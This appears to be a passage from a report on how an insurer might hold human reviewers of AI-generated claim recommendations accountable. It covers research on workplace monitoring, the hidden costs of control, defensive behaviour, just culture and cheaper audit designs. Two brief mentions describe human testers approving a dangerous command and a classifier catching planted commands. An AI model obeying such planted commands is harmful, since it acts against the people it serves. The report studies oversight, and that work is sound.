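
### Monitoring and stress

Audits and pattern reviews are forms of monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) pooled 94 samples covering 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring people at work improves their performance, though it did increase their stress.

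A second meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), combined 70 samples and found small average effects.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −.10 | −.16 to −.04 |
| Stress | .11 | .05 to .17 |
| Performance | −.01 | −.06 to .03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or theft | .09 | .02 to .16 |

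A correlation of .11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people. An insurer with ten reviewers probably wouldn't notice an effect that small, but correlations were stronger in some settings. Where employees also had performance targets, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −.25. Monitoring correlated with stress in real workplaces (.16) but not in laboratories (.00), perhaps because students in a laboratory study can leave after an hour.

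Expecting individual feedback restored checking in Cymek's pairs, but auditing approvals this way may hurt morale. Where the monitoring system gave people feedback, monitoring correlated at −.31 with job satisfaction and .27 with stress. Siegel and colleagues examined feedback only as an exploratory question, and being told your calls are too slow differs from being told you missed an invoice. Still, the insurer shouldn't assume that reviewers will welcome feedback just because it is milder than a fine.

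The finding on performance doesn't refute the case for audits. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis measured speed or output in simple tasks, or ratings of call-centre workers, not how often people catch rare errors. The meta-analysis also excluded studies of hand-washing in hospitals because they concerned a single, well-defined behaviour, and checking whether Ana read the file is arguably more like those studies. Two field studies in *The Invisible Eye?* are evidence against the finding. In the first, more frequent assessments were associated with better call quality.

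How an employer monitors people seems to matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, an earlier version of the larger review by Ravid, White and colleagues, reported better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* adds that monitoring harms job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish people, and that it is associated with worse outcomes when it is continuous or unpredictable. A random audit only works if people can't predict which claims will be picked, but the insurer can be open about everything else, including the audit rate, the standard and what follows from a bad result.

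### When monitoring weakens responsibility

Monitoring might cause the problem that audits are meant to solve. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, argue that people who know they are being monitored feel less responsible for their conduct, and so become more willing to break rules. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022), an article about the research, describes two studies in which monitored employees were more likely to do things such as cheat on a test, steal equipment or deliberately work slowly.

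An audit can itself diffuse responsibility between Ana and the auditor. If Ana believes the audit will catch anything serious, she has one more reason not to read page six. She may not realise that a 5% audit misses 19 errors in 20.

Monitoring and misconduct usually seem to be only weakly linked. Siegel and colleagues' analysis, which included data from Thiel's team, found a pooled correlation of .09, although Thiel told BRINK, a business website, that the link was strong. Some of the correlation may also exist because employers have more reason to monitor workplaces where people steal. That can't explain results from experiments in which researchers decide at random whom to monitor, so the experimental evidence deserves more weight than the surveys.

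*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* reports that fair treatment reduced the effect of monitoring on rule-breaking. This fits the behavior of the telephone fundraisers. Those who thought the company unfair cheated more when it seemed to check less. Letting Ana reply before anyone records an error against her takes half an hour, and may be worth the time for this reason alone.

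### The hidden costs of control

Economists also worry that people take control as a sign of distrust. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with a two-player game. The agent starts with 120 units of money and decides how much to give the principal, who receives two units for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum.

A purely selfish agent gives nothing unless forced, so a minimum can only help the principal. But an agent who would freely have given 30 units might feel insulted by a minimum of 10 and give exactly that. The principal, who receives double what the agent gives, would then get 20 units instead of 60. Most agents in the experiment gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

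Later results were weaker. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, reported an "unsuccessful replication" of one version of the experiment. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four repetitions with 476 people. Some agents gave less under control, but these reductions were usually too few or too small to outweigh what the principal gained from controlling selfish agents. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) reviewed studies from several countries, also called the evidence mixed, and suggested that local institutions might affect how people react to control.

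Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also paid 228 people a flat fee, so that their choices in the game didn't affect their earnings. In this group, the hidden costs of control did outweigh the benefits. People seem to resent control more when showing it doesn't reduce their earnings. If the insurer surveys its reviewers before introducing audits, it should therefore expect them to predict a worse reaction than it will see.

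The game also resembles a quota more than an audit. The agent learns from the 10-unit minimum how much is enough, and a reviewer who used to take six minutes would learn the same from a two-minute minimum review time. An audit of whether she found the relevant evidence sets no such minimum.

### Defensive behaviour

People who fear blame can check more carefully, but they can also protect themselves in ways that help nobody else. Doctors, for example, practise defensive medicine when they order unnecessary tests in case a patient sues. Claims reviewers can protect themselves in several similar ways.

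A reviewer can reject anything doubtful. If the ten reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of the 3,920 correct recommendations, somebody would have to sort out 196 extra claims a week. At 20 minutes each, those claims would take about 65 hours, almost twice as long as the audits. This is a realistic worry, because the experiments on second readers and on seeded test images both found more false alarms.

A reviewer can also pass the decision to a supervisor. If reviewers escalated one claim in ten, a supervisor would receive 400 a week, as many as a full-time reviewer handles. Both might skip reading the invoice, the supervisor because a trained reviewer had already seen the file, and the reviewer because the supervisor would decide.

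A reviewer can refuse a job that puts her name on other people's mistakes. Reviewers who can easily find other work are the most likely to leave, and they may well be the best ones. An insurer that replaces them with whoever will accept the risk could end up catching fewer errors, even if every decision is signed.

These measures do the most damage when they lead reviewers to hide their mistakes. Suppose Ana realises on Thursday that she wrongly denied a claim on Monday. If auditors find the error, she will have to spend four hours in retraining, but the chance that they find it is only 5%. Staying silent therefore means an average of 12 minutes of retraining. If owning up leads to anything worse than a 12-minute conversation, a self-interested reviewer will say nothing, and the customer will keep paying for a plumber herself. To get reports, the insurer has to treat self-reported mistakes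 far more gently than those it discovers.

### Just culture and its limits

Aviation and medicine have an answer to this, which they call just culture. Organisations that practise it don't punish people for honest mistakes, but they do punish recklessness. A common version, associated with the engineer and lawyer David Marx, distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

| Conduct | Example at the insurer | Response |
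|---|---|---|
| Human error | Ana reads the invoice but misreads the date | Support her and fix whatever made the error easy |
| At-risk behaviour | She has drifted into reading only the summary, as her colleagues do | Coach her and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | She approves 50 unopened files while knowing that some denials are wrong | Discipline her |

The response depends on the person's conduct rather than the damage. Misreading a date is an error even if the claim is worth $50,000, and approving 50 files without opening them is reckless even if all 50 approvals turn out to be right.

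The American aviation regulator also protects people who report their own mistakes. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others on its behalf since 1976. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the insurer could copy this arrangement by having staff report their mistakes to someone outside the claims department.

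Voluntary reporting works better for pilots than for approvers. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude usually finds out from an instrument or a controller, but a reviewer who never opened page six doesn't know she missed anything, so she has nothing to report. The insurer can learn about odd denials and near misses from voluntary reports, though it still needs audits to find the errors nobody noticed.

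Deciding which kind of conduct occurred is also difficult. Under the psychologist James Reason's substitution test, blaming someone makes little sense if a similarly qualified person would have done the same in the same circumstances. The test works well for isolated errors but less well for common ones. Most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a dangerous command, and if all ten reviewers skim their files, the test excuses each of them because the other nine would have skimmed too. That is close to the excuse Thompson rejected, that somebody else would have done it anyway.

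The test correctly suggests that dismissing Ana won't help, since her replacement will probably skim too. Someone should still answer for the skimming, and when a whole team fails the same way, it should be whoever set the quota, chose the tool or set the audit rate. But managers often decide what counts as error and what counts as recklessness, and a manager who set an impossible quota has an interest in calling the result recklessness.

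### Cheaper ways to run the measures

Asking for fewer approvals saves the most time. Suppose half of the 4,000 claims are simple and the tool gets 0.5% of them wrong. The simple claims then contain ten of the week's 80 errors. If reviewers catch half of those ten, letting the tool decide simple claims alone would let five more errors through and free 167 hours. Reviewers could then spend ten minutes on each remaining claim instead of five. They would make up for the five missed errors if their catch rate on the other 70 rose from 50% to 57%. Errors would also be more common in their queue, at 3.5% instead of 2%, which might help them stay alert. The insurer would still have to audit some of the simple claims, or nobody would notice if the tool started getting more of them wrong.

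Some developers already ration their attention in this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports a survey in which 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved attention. The danger is that the tool that made a mistake also selects which changes get checked.

The amount of paperwork can also depend on risk. If reviewers wrote reasons only for the 400 large claims, the writing would take just over three hours a week instead of 33. Reviewers could still put their names on each small claim, and an auditor could ask them about it the same day. The tool's owner would answer for the overall error rate on small claims.

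Process audits work with much smaller penalties than audits done only after a wrong decision. They may also seem fairer, since Ana controls whether she reads the invoice but not whether the tool is wrong that day.

Rotation would give reviewers a break from approving. If all ten shared the auditing, each would spend three hours and 20 minutes a week on it and would see the kinds of errors that colleagues miss. But they would be auditing people who will soon audit them, which would give them a reason to be lenient. Rotating them through customer appeals instead would avoid that conflict, and they would meet the people whose claims they had denied.

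The evidence for these changes is uneven:

| Change | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Fewer approvals | Partly. Anthropic's classifier beat human testers on planted commands, and reversals didn't rise as a share of all changes at the company He and colleagues studied, but neither compared randomly chosen teams |
| Naming or written reasons by level of risk | No published trial with approvers of AI output seems to exist |
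| Process audits | Experiments on human judgement favour accountability for process, but they didn't test audits of AI approvals |
| Rotation | No published trial with approvers of AI output seems to exist |
| Feedback before penalties | Partly. Expected feedback restored checking in Cymek's pairs, and letters reduced quetiapine prescribing, but nobody compared feedback first with penalties first |

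The insurer's trial of 10% and 2% audit rates could fill some of these gaps at little extra cost. Besides the catch rate, the insurer could compare how long claims waited, how many correct recommendations reviewers rejected, how many cases they escalated and how many of their own mistakes they reported. If heavier auditing raises the catch rate by ten points but self-reported mistakes fall to zero, the insurer should find out why before extending it to everyone.
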